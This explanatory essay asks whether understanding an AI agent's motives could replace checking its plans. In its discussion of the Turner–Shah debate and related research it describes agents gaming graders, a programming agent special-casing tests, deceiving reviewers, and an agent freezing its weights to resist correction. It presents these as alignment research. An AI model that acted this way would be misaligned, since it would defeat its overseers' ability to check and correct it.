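# Can mechanistic understanding of an agent's motivations replace evaluating its individual plans?

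## The question and the ideas it rests on

An AI agent works towards a goal over many steps by making a plan, acting, taking in the result and planning again. Most current agents run on large language models and can write software or do research for hours with little supervision. The people responsible for an agent need some reason to believe that its next action will be acceptable. They can judge its plans one at a time, before or after it carries them out, or they can try to find out why it makes the plans it does. If they understood that well enough, they might be able to trust plans that nobody had examined.

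Whether such knowledge could replace checking plans is a question in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. The question took its present form in late 2022, in an online discussion among alignment researchers. They were debating whether developers should train an agent to care about making diamonds, their stock example, or about making plans that a judge would rate highly for making diamonds. Late in the discussion, one participant suggested that overseers might no longer strictly need to evaluate individual plans once they understood how the agent's thinking develops over training and which motivations control its decisions. The participant added that they were not confident in this view. The main opponent found it reasonable, and the discussion more or less ended there, without anyone explaining how much understanding would be enough.

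### What a motive is

A motive here means a condition in the world, as the agent represents it, that the agent's decisions causally depend on. This definition applies whether or not the agent feels or wants anything. We can test whether a condition is a motive by changing what the agent registers about it, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the decision changes.

The standard illustration comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps from left to right past obstacles, on new levels generated by a program. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play the game by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network so that actions that led to reward become more likely. The agent earned its reward by reaching a coin, which was at the right-hand end of every training level.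 An agent that followed the coin would therefore have played those levels in the same way, and earned the same reward, as one that headed for the right-hand end. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agent still cleared the obstacles competently, but it generally headed for the end of the level and often ran straight past the coin. This happened much less when the researchers varied the coin's position in even a small percentage of the training levels.

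No amount of watching the agent on its training levels could have revealed this. Overseers of real agents have a similar problem, because their records cover situations that have already come up, but they want assurance about new situations (which researchers call "out of distribution").

Moving the coin rules out the possibility that the agent simply follows the coin, but it does not show whether the agent is heading for the wall at the end or just moving right whenever the way is clear. Distinguishing between those two would take another kind of altered level, and someone would have to think of the alternative explanation before designing it. Looking inside the network is appealing partly because it might reveal the right explanation without anyone having guessed it first.

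Guessing is harder when a network relies on conditions that a person would not. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers, collects examples. Image classifiers have recognised elephants by their skin texture more than their shape, and fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Researchers worked out only afterwards that a small network had learned to do modular addition (sums that wrap around, like hours on a clock) with a Fourier transform, a method based on waves. The fish classifier made the same kind of mistake as the CoinRun agent, because fingers and fish went together in its training, as the coin and the right-hand end did in the agent's.

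An agent may also have many motives, each active only some of the time. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who took part in the 2022 discussion, defines values as influences on decisions that operate in a range of contexts. Turner's *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading* (2022) describes a person's liking for candy as a few thousand small rules. One rule makes the person grab candy when it comes into the centre of view. Another makes getting candy the next subgoal when the person is hungry, low on sugar and able to get some. The person would still like candy without a few of these rules.

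Turner also describes a man who is kind everywhere except in one holiday home, where he becomes abusive towards his wife. Turner argues that a man who knows this about himself will stay away from the house. But an overseer who had studied him everywhere else would correctly explain nearly all his decisions and miss the harmful ones. Knowing that an agent "cares about" something is therefore of limited use without knowing in which situations it does.

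### Two ways to evaluate a plan

Plan evaluation means judging one proposed plan or action. It can be outcome-based, where the evaluator predicts or measures what the plan will bring about, or reason-based, where the evaluator looks at why the agent produced the plan without trying to foresee all its effects.

Suppose an agent that manages a lake proposes to release an engineered microbe into the water. An outcome-based evaluator has to predict what the microbe will do there, which may be beyond anyone's ability. A reason-based evaluator instead examines how the agent came to choose it. If the choice depended at every step only on clearing algae without harming the fish, the evaluator has some reason for confidence even without a full forecast.

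The two evaluations can give different results. A programming agent whose only motive is to make the tests pass may still write a good repair, because repairing the program was the easiest way to pass them. The plan is fine judged by its outcome, but the agent's reasons for choosing it suggest that it may leave the fault unfixed in the next task if there is an easier way to pass the tests.

Some of the disagreement in 2022 came from treating these as the same. The participant who insisted that overseers must evaluate plans accurately also said that the evaluation need not predict consequences, and that a well-founded judgement that the agent had made its plan to serve people's goals in the normal way would be enough. So two people can disagree about whether overseers may stop evaluating plans while having the same procedure in mind.

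### Three things to understand

"Mechanistic understanding" is also ambiguous. It can mean understanding how training formed an agent's motives, what mechanism persists in the trained network, or what state the agent is in during a particular decision. People can know any of these without knowing the others, as the CoinRun agent shows.

Researchers could train a hundred agents on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, test them all, and find that nearly all run past a coin that lies elsewhere. They would then have good grounds for predicting what the next agent trained this way will do, and they would know which change to the training levels prevents the behaviour. They would have learned this without examining the inside of any network, but they could not say which computation produces the behaviour.

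Now suppose someone receives a trained agent with no record of its training. They examine its network and find that a component that responds to the end wall drives the choice to move right, while the component that responds to coins has almost no effect on any action. This is knowledge of the standing mechanism. It helps them predict how the agent will behave in levels it has never played, but they cannot tell from it why training produced this arrangement, or whether a particular jump was a step towards the wall or a dodge around an obstacle.

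The agent's state during one decision is narrower still. If an observer freezes the game at one frame, erases the agent's internal representation of the coin, and sees the chosen action change from "jump" to "run right", then that jump depended on the coin. The agent may still ignore coins in its other decisions, including those on every other level.

The review by Sharkey and colleagues similarly distinguishes research into why a model made a particular decision from research into how a model solves a whole class of problems. They reserve the name "mechanistic interpretability" for the second kind. They define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. Anyone who wants to stop looking at plans needs to meet the more demanding part of this definition,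 predicting behaviour on inputs that nobody has chosen in advance.

The participant who raised the possibility in 2022 was thinking of the training and the standing mechanism. In the same message, the participant also mentioned reading the agent's reasons for a particular plan, but as a way of getting assurance about that plan.

### Looking inside a network

A language model splits text into short pieces and passes each piece through a stack of layers. An activation is the list of numbers, often several thousand long, that represents the model's internal state at one layer and one position in the text. Developers can record activations exactly, but it is hard to know what the numbers mean.

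Sharkey and colleagues explain that single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated kinds of thing, as do attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between positions in the text. Reading the numbers in an activation one at a time therefore reveals little, so researchers treat the whole list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and look for meaningful directions in it. A feature is a direction in that space that stands for a recognisable concept, such as "this code contains a mistake". The further the activation lies along the direction, the more strongly the feature is present.

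A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding features when nobody knows beforehand which ones exist. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a very long list. In its basic form it turns an activation x into a set of strengths f = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and then rebuilds the activation as x̂ = Df + c. Training makes the following quantity small:

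‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many entries at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Each column of D is a candidate feature. A person or another model labels it after looking at the texts in which it is strongest, and the label is a hypothesis. The reconstruction always loses some information, so a motive could in principle be in the part the autoencoder misses. A newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, describes an activation in ordinary sentences instead of as a list of features.

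Steering tests such hypotheses. The researcher changes the activations while the network runs, for instance by replacing x with x + αv, where v is the feature's direction and α sets the size of the push, and checks whether the behaviour changes as predicted. These tests matter because a motive is by definition a cause. Sharkey and colleagues caution that probes, simple classifiers that read a concept off the activations, pick up correlations and not necessarily causes. A probe might read the coin's position perfectly from the activations of a CoinRun agent that ignores coins. Steering can also mislead, because a large push can take the network into states that it never reaches in normal use, and its behaviour there may be a poor guide to its normal behaviour.

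A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes before it answers or acts, and anyone can read it without special tools. It can influence the decision, because the model produces each new word based on the words before it. But a model can also write down reasons that didn't affect what it did and leave out reasons that did. A chain of thought is therefore evidence about the agent's state during one decision, and overseers need some other way to check how reliable that evidence is.

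### What "replace" would require

In its strongest sense, replacement means that overseers examine the agent, approve it and then let it act without checking any of its individual plans. Their account of its motives would have to cover every situation the agent might encounter. It would also have to stay true over time, although further training can change a network and an agent that keeps notes can change its own circumstances. Good motives would have to be enough to produce good plans, which is doubtful for an agent that can be mistaken about the world. A wrong account of the motives would also affect every plan that depends on them, rather than the single plan affected by a reviewer's mistake.

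In a weaker sense of replacement, overseers still check plans, but fewer of them. To do this, they need to know where their understanding is incomplete, which is much easier than having no gaps. Someone who knew only that the coin had always been at the right-hand end in training could let the CoinRun agent play levels of that sort unwatched, and check only the levels where the coin is somewhere else. Partial understanding is useful here, and becomes more useful as it improves. In the strongest sense of replacement, by contrast, an account with one serious gap may be no safer than no account.

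Replacement can also mean that a person or program still checks every plan, but examines the agent's reasons for it instead of a forecast of its results. This is reason-based plan evaluation, which both sides in 2022 accepted as a promising way to judge plans. It relies less on the overseers' general theory of the agent and more on their instruments, which must give the right reading for a single decision, quickly enough to be useful, even if training has rewarded the agent for looking good on them. Whether to call this replacing evaluation is a question of terminology. The practical difference is that the instruments must keep working for as long as the agent runs.

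## The case for replacement

Supporters of replacement doubt that checking an agent's plans can work. An agent that considers a great many plans will eventually find one that looks much better than it is, and if it chooses plans by how good they look, it will choose that one. Supporters conclude that developers should instead work on the agent's motives, so that it has no reason to look for such plans.

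### Why the best-graded plan disappoints

Suppose a grader scores some plans a little too high and others a little too low, but is correct on average. Someone who always carries out the highest-scoring plan will still be disappointed on average, an effect decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) uses a simple example from the analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler, in which every option is worth zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of one. The highest of three estimates averages 0.85, and the highest of ten averages 1.54. Since the chosen option is worth zero, it falls short of its estimate by the full amount.

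The proof takes one line. Write v for a plan's true value and g for its grade, and let c be the plan with the highest grade and b the plan that is truly best. Then

g(c) − v(c) ≥ g(c) − v(b) ≥ g(b) − v(b)

The first step holds because no plan is worth more than b, and the second because no plan has a higher grade than c. The right-hand side is the grading error for one fixed plan, which averages zero. The left-hand side, the amount by which the grader overrates the chosen plan, must therefore average at least zero.

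Usually some plans really are better than others, so a high grade is partly deserved. Let a plan's true value V and its grading error E each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, independently of each other. The grade is G = V + E, which has variance 2. If m(n) is the average maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, then the best of n grades averages √2 × m(n). True value and error contribute equally to the spread of the grades, so on average half of any grade is true value and half is error. The expected overstatement is therefore

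√2 × m(n) / 2 = m(n) / √2

*Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives m(n) ≈ (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴ for n up to 100 million, which leads to these averages:

| Plans considered | Grade of the chosen plan | Its true value | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

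The curse alone does not make grading hopeless. Considering more plans increases the overstatement, but it also increases the true value of the chosen plan. In this example, the larger search is still worthwhile, and anyone who knows how the values and errors vary can correct the grades by halving them. Smith and Winkler recommended a correction of this kind, which combines each estimate with what one would have expected beforehand. Ben-Haim objects that people often don't know the distributions they would need. The curse is also weaker when the options differ more in true value, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed in a correction to their original figures, and when the same error affects every grade.

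The problem becomes much worse when the errors have heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are far more common than under a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) examines language models trained to maximise a flawed measure of reward. It proves that in many cases the true value falls to zero as the optimisation becomes stronger, despite the usual penalty for straying from the original model's behaviour. When the flaws are less severe, the true value rises without limit.

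A small change to the worked example shows how considering more plans can lead to a worse choice. Suppose that the grader mistakenly adds 1,000 points to one plan in a million, and that these plans are otherwise no better or worse than the rest. An agent that considers 1,000 plans will almost never find one, so its choice is still worth 2.3 on average. An agent that considers a million has a 63% chance of finding one, and will choose it if it does. Overall, the true value of this agent's choice averages only about 1.4. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a wider search can always find rarer plans with even larger errors.

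The case against grading every plan therefore depends on how bad the grader's worst mistakes are. Alex Turner thinks that any grader people could build would make catastrophic ones. Turner imagines a panel of enhanced humans who spend 5,000 years thinking about each plan before scoring it, and argues that some possible plan would still impair the panel and make it return an enormous score. Turner was about 95% confident that people will not train a grader that is secure against an agent of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is reasonably smarter than the agent.

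Turner argues that judging a plan stops being easier than thinking of one when the planner knows how the grader works and writes the plan to fool it. Turner also thinks a grader for a simple task, such as planting flowers, would be as exploitable as one for human happiness. Turner allows some exceptions. A grader that gives full marks to one prewritten plan and zero to everything else is safe, but it is useful only to people who already know what they want the agent to do. An agent limited to a few simple actions also has little opportunity to exploit its grader.

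### Caring about the work or about the grade

The worked example assumes that the agent finds the grader's mistakes by chance. Turner is more concerned about agents that look for them. A grader-optimizer is motivated to get high scores from a grader, whereas a values-executor acts directly on a motive such as making diamonds.

Turner explains the difference with the example of a mother whose son is getting into trouble at school. She can make him care about working hard and behaving well, or she can make him care about doing whatever she would judge to be working hard and behaving well. At first the two versions of the boy act alike. As the second boy gets cleverer, he learns to predict his mother's judgements, including their flaws. She has a crush on the gym teacher, so he finds that plans that keep him near the gym teacher get slightly better ratings, and he puts a little less effort into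 his work. Eventually he discovers that a pattern of scribbles on a blackboard would get a rating of ten million from her instead of the usual eight or nine. The first boy may be just as clever, but he has no reason to draw the scribbles because drawing them is not hard work.

The second boy consults his own model of his mother, and the flaws in that model are enough to mislead him, even if he never interferes with her judgement or shows her the plan. Protecting the real grader from tampering would therefore not solve the problem.

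Turner's criticism is about what the trained agent cares about, and does not rule out using grades to train it. Rewards change the network, but the agent need not end up pursuing them, as the CoinRun agent shows. A person can also rate a few options without being a grader-optimizer. Someone who thinks of five things to do with their brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is using a rating to have a good day. They would be a grader-optimizer if their only aim in life were to find the plan they would rate as the most fun.

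Turner's central claim is that motives direct the search for plans, and so do not have to withstand it. Turner illustrates this with the first boy's morning at school. The boy's friends are talking about a video game. He predicts that if he stays with them, he will still be thinking about the game in his maths class and will learn less. Because he cares about working hard, this prediction prompts him to look for a way out, and he walks off to ask another boy about a homework problem. He never searches for the plan he would rate most highly for hard work. His motive determines which problems he notices, which plans he thinks of and when he stops thinking.

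A grader-optimizer's grader must correctly grade every plan the agent can imagine, because the agent is looking for plans that the grader gets wrong. A motive that directs the search only has to lead to reasonable choices among the plans the agent actually considers. Turner compares a student who cares slightly more about grades and studies test-taking tricks with one who cares slightly more about learning and forgets some quizzes while reading extra physics books. Both will probably do well at school. On this view, an agent's motives can differ somewhat from the intended ones without leading to disaster.

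Turner also expects an agent that can predict its own thinking to protect itself from the worst mistakes. Suppose such an agent wants diamonds, and one line of thought would lead it to simulate a superintelligence that talks it into a worthless plan. If the agent can foresee this, it will avoid that line of thought, because following it would lead to fewer diamonds. A grader-optimizer has the opposite incentive, because it wants the high rating that such persuasion would produce. The protection works only when the agent can foresee that a thought will mislead it.

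This suggests that overseers would find a values-executor's plans easier to check, because the agent did not design them to fool anyone, but it does not show that overseers can stop checking. Showing that would also require explaining how developers could know the agent's motives are good without judging the plans that come from them.

### One requirement against two

The participant who raised the possibility of replacement in the 2022 discussion tried to explain this. They began by comparing what has to go right in each design for developers to get an agent that makes diamonds.

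For a grader-optimizer to work as intended, its decisions must come to depend on the grader's scores, and the grader must give its best scores only to plans that really produce diamonds, whatever plans the agent thinks of. A values-executor has no separate grader, so the only requirement is that its decisions come to depend on whether they will produce diamonds.

The participant argued that both agents need a correct concept. The values-executor needs one of a diamond, which the comparison may seem to take for granted, and the grader-optimizer needs one of the grader and its scores. The participant said that "diamond" is not obviously harder to learn, and thought that even if it were, the extra difficulty would be much smaller than the difficulty of finding a grader the agent cannot exploit.

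The two agents would also improve in different ways. An agent that cares about diamonds has a reason to get better at examining plans, avoiding silly mistakes and recognising when someone is trying to fool it, because these skills lead to more diamonds, so developers could leave much of that work to the agent. A grader-optimizer has a reason to get better at obtaining high grades, which remain a good guide to diamonds only if developers keep the grader good enough that the agent can't fool it.

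This is a reasonable case for preferring values-executors, but the number of requirements does not show how hard each one is to meet. Both designs need the agent's decisions to depend on what the developers intended, and in CoinRun they did not. Rohin Shah, the main opponent in the discussion, replied that developers could not achieve that dependence without accurately evaluating the agent's plans during training, since they would otherwise reward plans that came from the wrong motives.

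### Reading the reasons during training

The participant answered that developers could evaluate the agent's reasons instead of its individual plans. Training strengthens whatever computation produced a rewarded action. If developers could understand that computation, they could choose which reasons to strengthen and which to weaken.

Suppose a programming agent passes the tests on two tasks. On the first it repaired the fault, but on the second it noticed that the tests check only three inputs and wrote code that returns the right answers for those three. A reward for passing the tests strengthens both habits. Developers who could read the agent's reasons could reward only the first, even if the programs were too long for anyone to review. They would only have to distinguish trying to repair a program from trying to satisfy the tests, and that distinction is much simpler than the programs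 themselves. This depends on the readings staying accurate when training rewards the agent for having reasons that look good, which researchers have begun to test.

The participant acknowledged that the same instruments could also make a grader-optimizer safer. Operators could check whether the agent expects a high grade because the plan is good or because it has found a way to fool the grader. But they would have to keep checking for as long as the agent runs. The agent would not want the check to succeed, and a single failure could be serious. The participant saw no reason to accept this if the same understanding would let developers give the agent the right motive in the first place. Replacement looks most attractive in that case, because most of the work of understanding the agent would happen before anyone relies on it.

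The participant also doubted that overseers could judge complicated plans by reading them. Plans branch, because what the agent does next depends on what has happened so far. If each of ten steps can turn out in three ways, there are 59,049 possible sequences of events, and the harmful one may be very unlikely. A plan can also include a harmless-looking step, such as "build a second agent to handle purchasing", that leaves later decisions to a system that doesn't exist yet, so a reviewer would have to predict what that system will do. The participant expected that a sufficiently capable agent trying to deceive its reviewers would succeed, even if they examined the plan and could not see how.

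Understanding the agent's motives would help with all three difficulties. The same motives guide the agent on every branch, including those nobody has thought of. An agent that cares about the intended goal has a reason to build successors that also serve that goal, although it may not know how. An agent with the right motives is not trying to deceive its reviewers. This is why the participant suggested that overseers might eventually stop evaluating individual plans.

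### Two recipes for giving an AI a goal

If developers understood a network well enough, they might be able to set its goal directly, without rewarding the right behaviour. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, proposed a way to do this in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), under the slogan "retarget the search".

The proposal assumes that the AI will develop an internal concept for something its developers would be happy for it to pursue, such as what the user intends. It also assumes that the AI will develop a general-purpose search process, a part of the network that works out how to achieve whatever goal it is given. Developers would then find both and rewire the network so that the search always works towards that concept. Wentworth expected that they would have to repeat this during training, while the search process was still forming, and that they might need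 to combine several of the AI's concepts to form the target.

Wentworth argued that this method would completely solve the problem of getting an AI to pursue a chosen target. Someone would still have to choose the target, and Wentworth did not consider the method robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where aiming at slightly the wrong thing could be fatal.

In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, readers questioned whether trained networks contain such a search process. One pointed to Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with many shortcuts for judging whether a move helps to win. Changing its goal to keeping as many pawns as possible would be easy, but the shortcuts would be useless and its tables of solved endgames would have to be recomputed. Most of a trained network's skill may similarly be in shortcuts that suit only its original goal.

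Wentworth replied that a general search process can produce its own shortcuts. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which is a useful guide wherever the exit is. People also seem to have a search process that accepts new goals. Wentworth's example was a colleague whose job had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. Another commenter came to accept that a network could work like this, but still expected real systems to rely more on skills specific to their training. The commenter added that retargeting is useless until the tools are very good, whereas a partial reading of an AI's thoughts could already help people checking its behaviour.

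Retargeting was still Wentworth's plan at the end of 2025. In an update to *The Plan*, Wentworth (2025) describes the main obstacle as understanding abstraction, meaning why some ways of summarising the world are natural for any mind to use. Wentworth reports mathematical progress on which information such summaries must contain, but calls the question of how networks come to represent the world "wide open". A commenter objected that concepts such as love and humour may depend on how human minds are built, in which case an AI might not have a version of them that developers could safely use as a goal.

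In 2023, Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might work if it learned the way the brain does, suggested a different approach. Byrnes considers systems in which one part produces thoughts and another gives each thought a positive or negative value, which determines whether the system acts on it. Developers could find the activity that represents "human flourishing" in such a system and give it a very high value, so that the system would favor plans involving human flourishing. Byrnes compares this to hearing the person you most admire say that the moon is wonderful. If this impressed you enough, you might oppose anyone who wanted to blow up the moon, start collecting moon-themed trading cards and volunteer for a lunar mission.

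They might find that activity by recording the network while it watches videos in which people say "human flourishing". They would then have to check that the activity represents human flourishing and not, for example, someone talking about it in a video. Byrnes thinks it would be harder to find the concept "I am being helpful" in this way. Developers would need to catch the AI being sincerely helpful, and its behaviour would look the same if it were only pretending.

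Byrnes answers the worry that the AI would deceive itself much as Turner does. Someone who loves the moon and hears of a plot to destroy it would reject a plan to tape a white paper circle to the ceiling and learn to believe it is the moon, because they would judge that plan by their present feelings about the real moon.

Byrnes called the plan the least bad one available and saw no strong reason to believe that it would work or that it wouldn't. Developers would have to intervene after the AI had learned the concept of human flourishing but before it was able and willing to resist them. If they set the value of everything else to zero, the AI might not recharge its batteries. It would have to learn to value useful habits again, and it might come to value them more than human flourishing. As it learned more, its concept of human flourishing might also split into several ideas, and the plan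 gives developers no control over which of these the AI would care about.

### What Turner concedes

Turner accepts that values-executors can be fooled. A reader suggested that the boy who cares about working hard might read some popular neuroscience, conclude that brain surgery would make him more hardworking, and ask a friend to operate. He would die because he misjudged the plan's effects, even though he had the intended motive. Turner agreed that this could happen, but replied that serious mistakes are less likely because the boy would not be looking for them. Turner also agreed that someone who controlled what the boy sees could lead him into bad plans.

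An agent with several motives can even mislead itself. Turner describes a person who wants a golden laptop and also cares about helping others. Wanting the laptop leads the person to plan to buy it, and also to think that the purchase will help people by stimulating the economy. The plan then appeals more to their altruism. Turner predicts that sufficiently intelligent agents will overcome this by getting their motives to cooperate, but such agents don't exist yet.

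The argument also does not show that developers can give an agent the right motive. Turner says it is meant only to show which kind of motive is worth aiming for. Turner suggests instilling a diamond motive by rewarding a pretrained model when it collects diamonds, but acknowledges that this leaves open questions. A pretrained model would probably already have a concept of diamonds, which may help, but in CoinRun, rewarding the right thing was not enough to instil the right motive.

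## The case for continuing to evaluate plans

Rohin Shah agreed that an agent with exactly the right motives would have no reason to fool a grader, but asked how developers would produce one. The mother in Turner's example might try to teach her son to work hard and end up teaching him something slightly different. Shah imagined a boy who values challenging things that require hard work, so he keeps enrolling in harder courses and getting worse grades. The boy isn't trying to fool his mother, but she still doesn't get what she wanted.

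### One problem behind two

The case for replacement counted two requirements for a grader-optimizer and one for a values-executor. Shah thought the count was misleading because both requirements depend on the same thing, which is judging accurately what a model produces. The argument has three steps:

1. Developers instil a motive by rewarding some plans and not others. If they misjudge plans, they will sometimes reward one that came from the wrong motive, and training will strengthen that motive. Instilling the right motive therefore requires accurate judgement of plans.
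2. Anyone who can judge plans accurately already has a sound grader.
3. So developers who can instil the right motive can also build a sound grader, and the grader-optimizer's extra requirement costs them nothing more.

Shah gave two examples of how a diamond motive could go wrong. Developers might reward a plan that produced only pictures of diamonds, mistaking them for real ones, and the agent might then come to favour pictures. Or they might reward a plan that did produce diamonds, but which the agent chose because it would make "pretty, transparent rocks", and much later the agent would fill the universe with clear quartz.

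In the quartz example, the developers judged the outcome correctly and still strengthened the wrong motive. The same thing happened in CoinRun, where every reward was correct. Even perfect knowledge of outcomes would not have prevented these failures, so for the first step to work, "accurate judgement" has to include judging the agent's reasons.

Turner replied that motives don't have to be perfect, because an agent that lost its rule for adjusting plans to include more diamonds would still make diamonds in other ways. Shah answered that wrong rules are much more dangerous than missing ones. A rule that favours pictures of diamonds directs the agent's search just as a rule favouring diamonds would, so a more capable agent will produce more pictures. Shah added that graders don't have to be perfect either, only good enough that the agent in question can't exploit their mistakes.

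Shah then challenged supporters of values-executors to describe a failure of grader-optimizers that has no equally likely counterpart in values-executors. For example, a grader-optimizer might alter its brain so that it seems to have many diamonds. But a values-executor rewarded whenever it saw diamonds might come to care about seeing them, and alter its brain in the same way.

The participant who had raised the possibility of replacing plan evaluation answered that a grader-optimizer is motivated to manipulate its grader even when training has gone as planned. Shah replied that a plan for building a grader-optimizer includes a grader it can't manipulate. Comparing a grader-optimizer with a flawed grader to a values-executor with flawless motives assumes success only for the values-executor. The participant agreed that the choice between the designs was not obvious, but still found values-executors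 more promising.

### How much accuracy each design needs

Shah called this argument "very loose" and pointed out a gap in it. Solving 80% of the problem of judging plans might be enough for developers to instil a good motive, whereas a grader-optimizer might need a solution more than 99% complete.

One reason to expect such a difference is that developers can choose training tasks whose results they can check, while a grader has to score whatever the agent comes up with. Mistakes may also do less harm in training. Suppose developers wrongly reward one training plan in a hundred, and the mistakes are unrelated. The mistakes push the agent in different directions, while the correct rewards mostly push it the same way. If a grader has the same error rate, a grader-optimizer that considers 1,000 plans has about ten overrated ones to choose from.

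The comparison changes if the mistakes follow a pattern. If all the wrongly rewarded plans include a report of work the agent never did, training teaches the agent to write such reports. Reinforcement learning tends to make the problem worse, because it tries many outputs and makes the high-scoring ones more common. So the developers of a values-executor have to worry about patterns in their mistakes even when they make few.

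The first step would also fail if developers could instil a motive without rewarding plans. Wentworth's proposal to retarget an AI's search and Byrnes's proposal to give one concept a high value would both do this, but nobody can yet carry out either on a capable agent. Even if someone could, tools precise enough to find and set a motive would probably also help explain why the agent made a particular plan, and Shah counts such explanations as evaluation.

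### Reading the reasons once or every time

The participant proposed a different common cause, the difficulty of understanding the reasons for a model's decisions. Shah did not object, because Shah already counted reading those reasons as evaluation.

This narrows the disagreement. Both sides expect overseers to rely on the agent's reasons, but they disagree about whether overseers must read those reasons for each plan or can stop once they understand the agent well enough.

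Suppose an agent has a bad motive that will lead it to make ten harmful plans over a year. One group of overseers examines the agent once and has a 90% chance of finding the motive. If they miss it, all ten plans go ahead, so the agent carries out one harmful plan on average. Another group reads the reasons for every plan, has a 90% chance of catching each harmful one, and shuts the agent down the first time it does. Under this group, the agent carries out about 0.11 harmful plans on average.

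The second group's advantage depends on its checks failing independently. If the agent represents its motive in a form the instruments can't detect, they will miss it all ten times. Repeated checks also don't reduce the risk from the first harmful plan, which has a 10% chance of going ahead in both cases. If one such plan would be irreversible, reading the reasons every time is no safer than a single examination of the same quality.

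But a single examination could miss a motive that is active only in certain situations, like that of the man in the holiday home. Someone who reads the reasons for each plan will be looking when the motive is active.

### When developers don't know what they want

The participant asked why developers with such good tools wouldn't simply give the agent the goals they want it to have. Shah's main answer was that they don't know what those goals are. They might prefer an agent that follows a process they approve of, such as producing one scientific innovation and doing nothing else, or helping them with philosophy until they have worked out their goals. Shah thought values-executors were a poor fit for such tasks and expected some third design to suit them better, but would choose a grader-optimizer over a values-executor if those were the only options.

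Suppose developers can't decide whether they want diamonds or sapphires. To train a values-executor, they have to choose which to reward, but a grader can give its highest score to a plan that helps them decide.

The participant pointed out that developers can teach a goal without being able to define it. For example, researchers have used people's judgements of an agent's attempts to train it to do a backflip, without having to write down what a backflip is. The main advantage of a grader is that people can change it after training and the agent's behaviour will change with it. The participant agreed that this is useful, but thought that ordinary motives can offer something similar, since an agent that wants to help people who are hurt has to find out what would help them.

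An agent with a fixed motive may accept change less readily. The participant acknowledged that a values-executor would want to preserve its values, and that one with the wrong values might even freeze its own weights (the numbers that training adjusts) to protect those values. This is a good reason to make sure people can correct an agent while they are still deciding what they want, but a weaker reason to check every plan, because people can change an agent's instructions without reviewing everything it did under the old ones.

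### The agent's own evaluations

One of Turner's readers objected that agents can't avoid evaluating plans. An agent can sometimes copy what people do, or practise a task until it no longer needs to plan. When it can do neither, it has to use its model of the world to predict where different plans would lead, and choose between them. To choose, it must score the predictions, and outside games with clear rules the scores will be learned estimates.

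The reader was fairly optimistic about agents that choose plans by their scores. Go programs do this without trouble because their score is exactly right. An agent with a learned score could track how uncertain that score is, and so avoid trusting very high scores too much.

Turner replied that the argument for values-executors was never an argument against planning with a world model. The objection does show that something has to evaluate plans, but that could be the agent itself, without a person checking its work. The objection still matters to overseers because the agent's estimates will contain errors, and an agent that compares many plans is subject to the optimizer's curse whether a person or its own network scores them.

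Shah described how this could happen to an agent that cares about diamonds. The agent discovers a cheaper manufacturing process that leaves some impurities, and has to decide whether the product still counts as diamond. It runs so many factories that even a 0.001% saving is worth a lot, so it keeps finding reasons to test the limits of the concept. The participant expected the agent to notice this danger and guard against it, for example by refusing to relax its standard today if that would lead it to accept obvious non-diamonds later. The participant guessed, with low confidence, that it would end up tolerating about as much impurity as it had learned to accept when it first formed the concept. Developers with stricter standards would have to inspect the diamonds.

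### Judging behaviour or reading motives

Joe Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025) starts from a problem that affects every way of producing a safe motive. Developers want to know that a powerful AI would turn down an opportunity to take control from people, but they can't safely offer it a real one. They have to rely on what they learn in safe situations and may not get a second chance if they are wrong.

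Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, compares two ways of learning about an AI. One is to study its behaviour, reward what developers want and search for situations in which it misbehaves. Carlsmith thinks this could be extremely powerful, because developers can run an AI through a vast number of situations and change one detail at a time, which nobody can do with a human. When the AI's work becomes too difficult for people to judge, developers need scalable oversight, which means using other AIs to help judge it. A trusted older model might check a newer one, perhaps with many copies of the older model working together or with more time to think.

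Alternatively, developers can read the AI's motives directly from its internal workings, and ideally write new ones. Carlsmith considers this the better position. Someone who could reliably write an AI's motives would have solved the problem of controlling them, and would only need to choose safe ones.

Carlsmith has described many scalable oversight proposals as much closer to "executable" than existing plans for reading and writing motives. A plan is executable if people know fairly concretely what to do and mainly need the resources to do it. Plans to read and write motives tend to depend on major breakthroughs or on help from future AIs. They may also face limits that no amount of work can overcome, since very capable AIs might think in concepts that people can't understand. In Carlsmith's view, the most practical form of transparency is to build agents that do their important reasoning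 in readable text, although the text may not reflect what drives their decisions.

Carlsmith also worries about judging behaviour. If the gap in ability is large enough, extra copies and extra time may not help, just as a giant team of average crowd workers might never learn to evaluate string theory research. Developers would then have to judge the process that produced the work, which again means understanding the AI's reasons. An AI that hides bad motives will also try to behave like one with good motives, and if it is skilled enough, its behaviour may not reveal the difference. Carlsmith's comparison is therefore a reason to start by judging behaviour, but it gives little assurance that this will be enough for the most capable systems.

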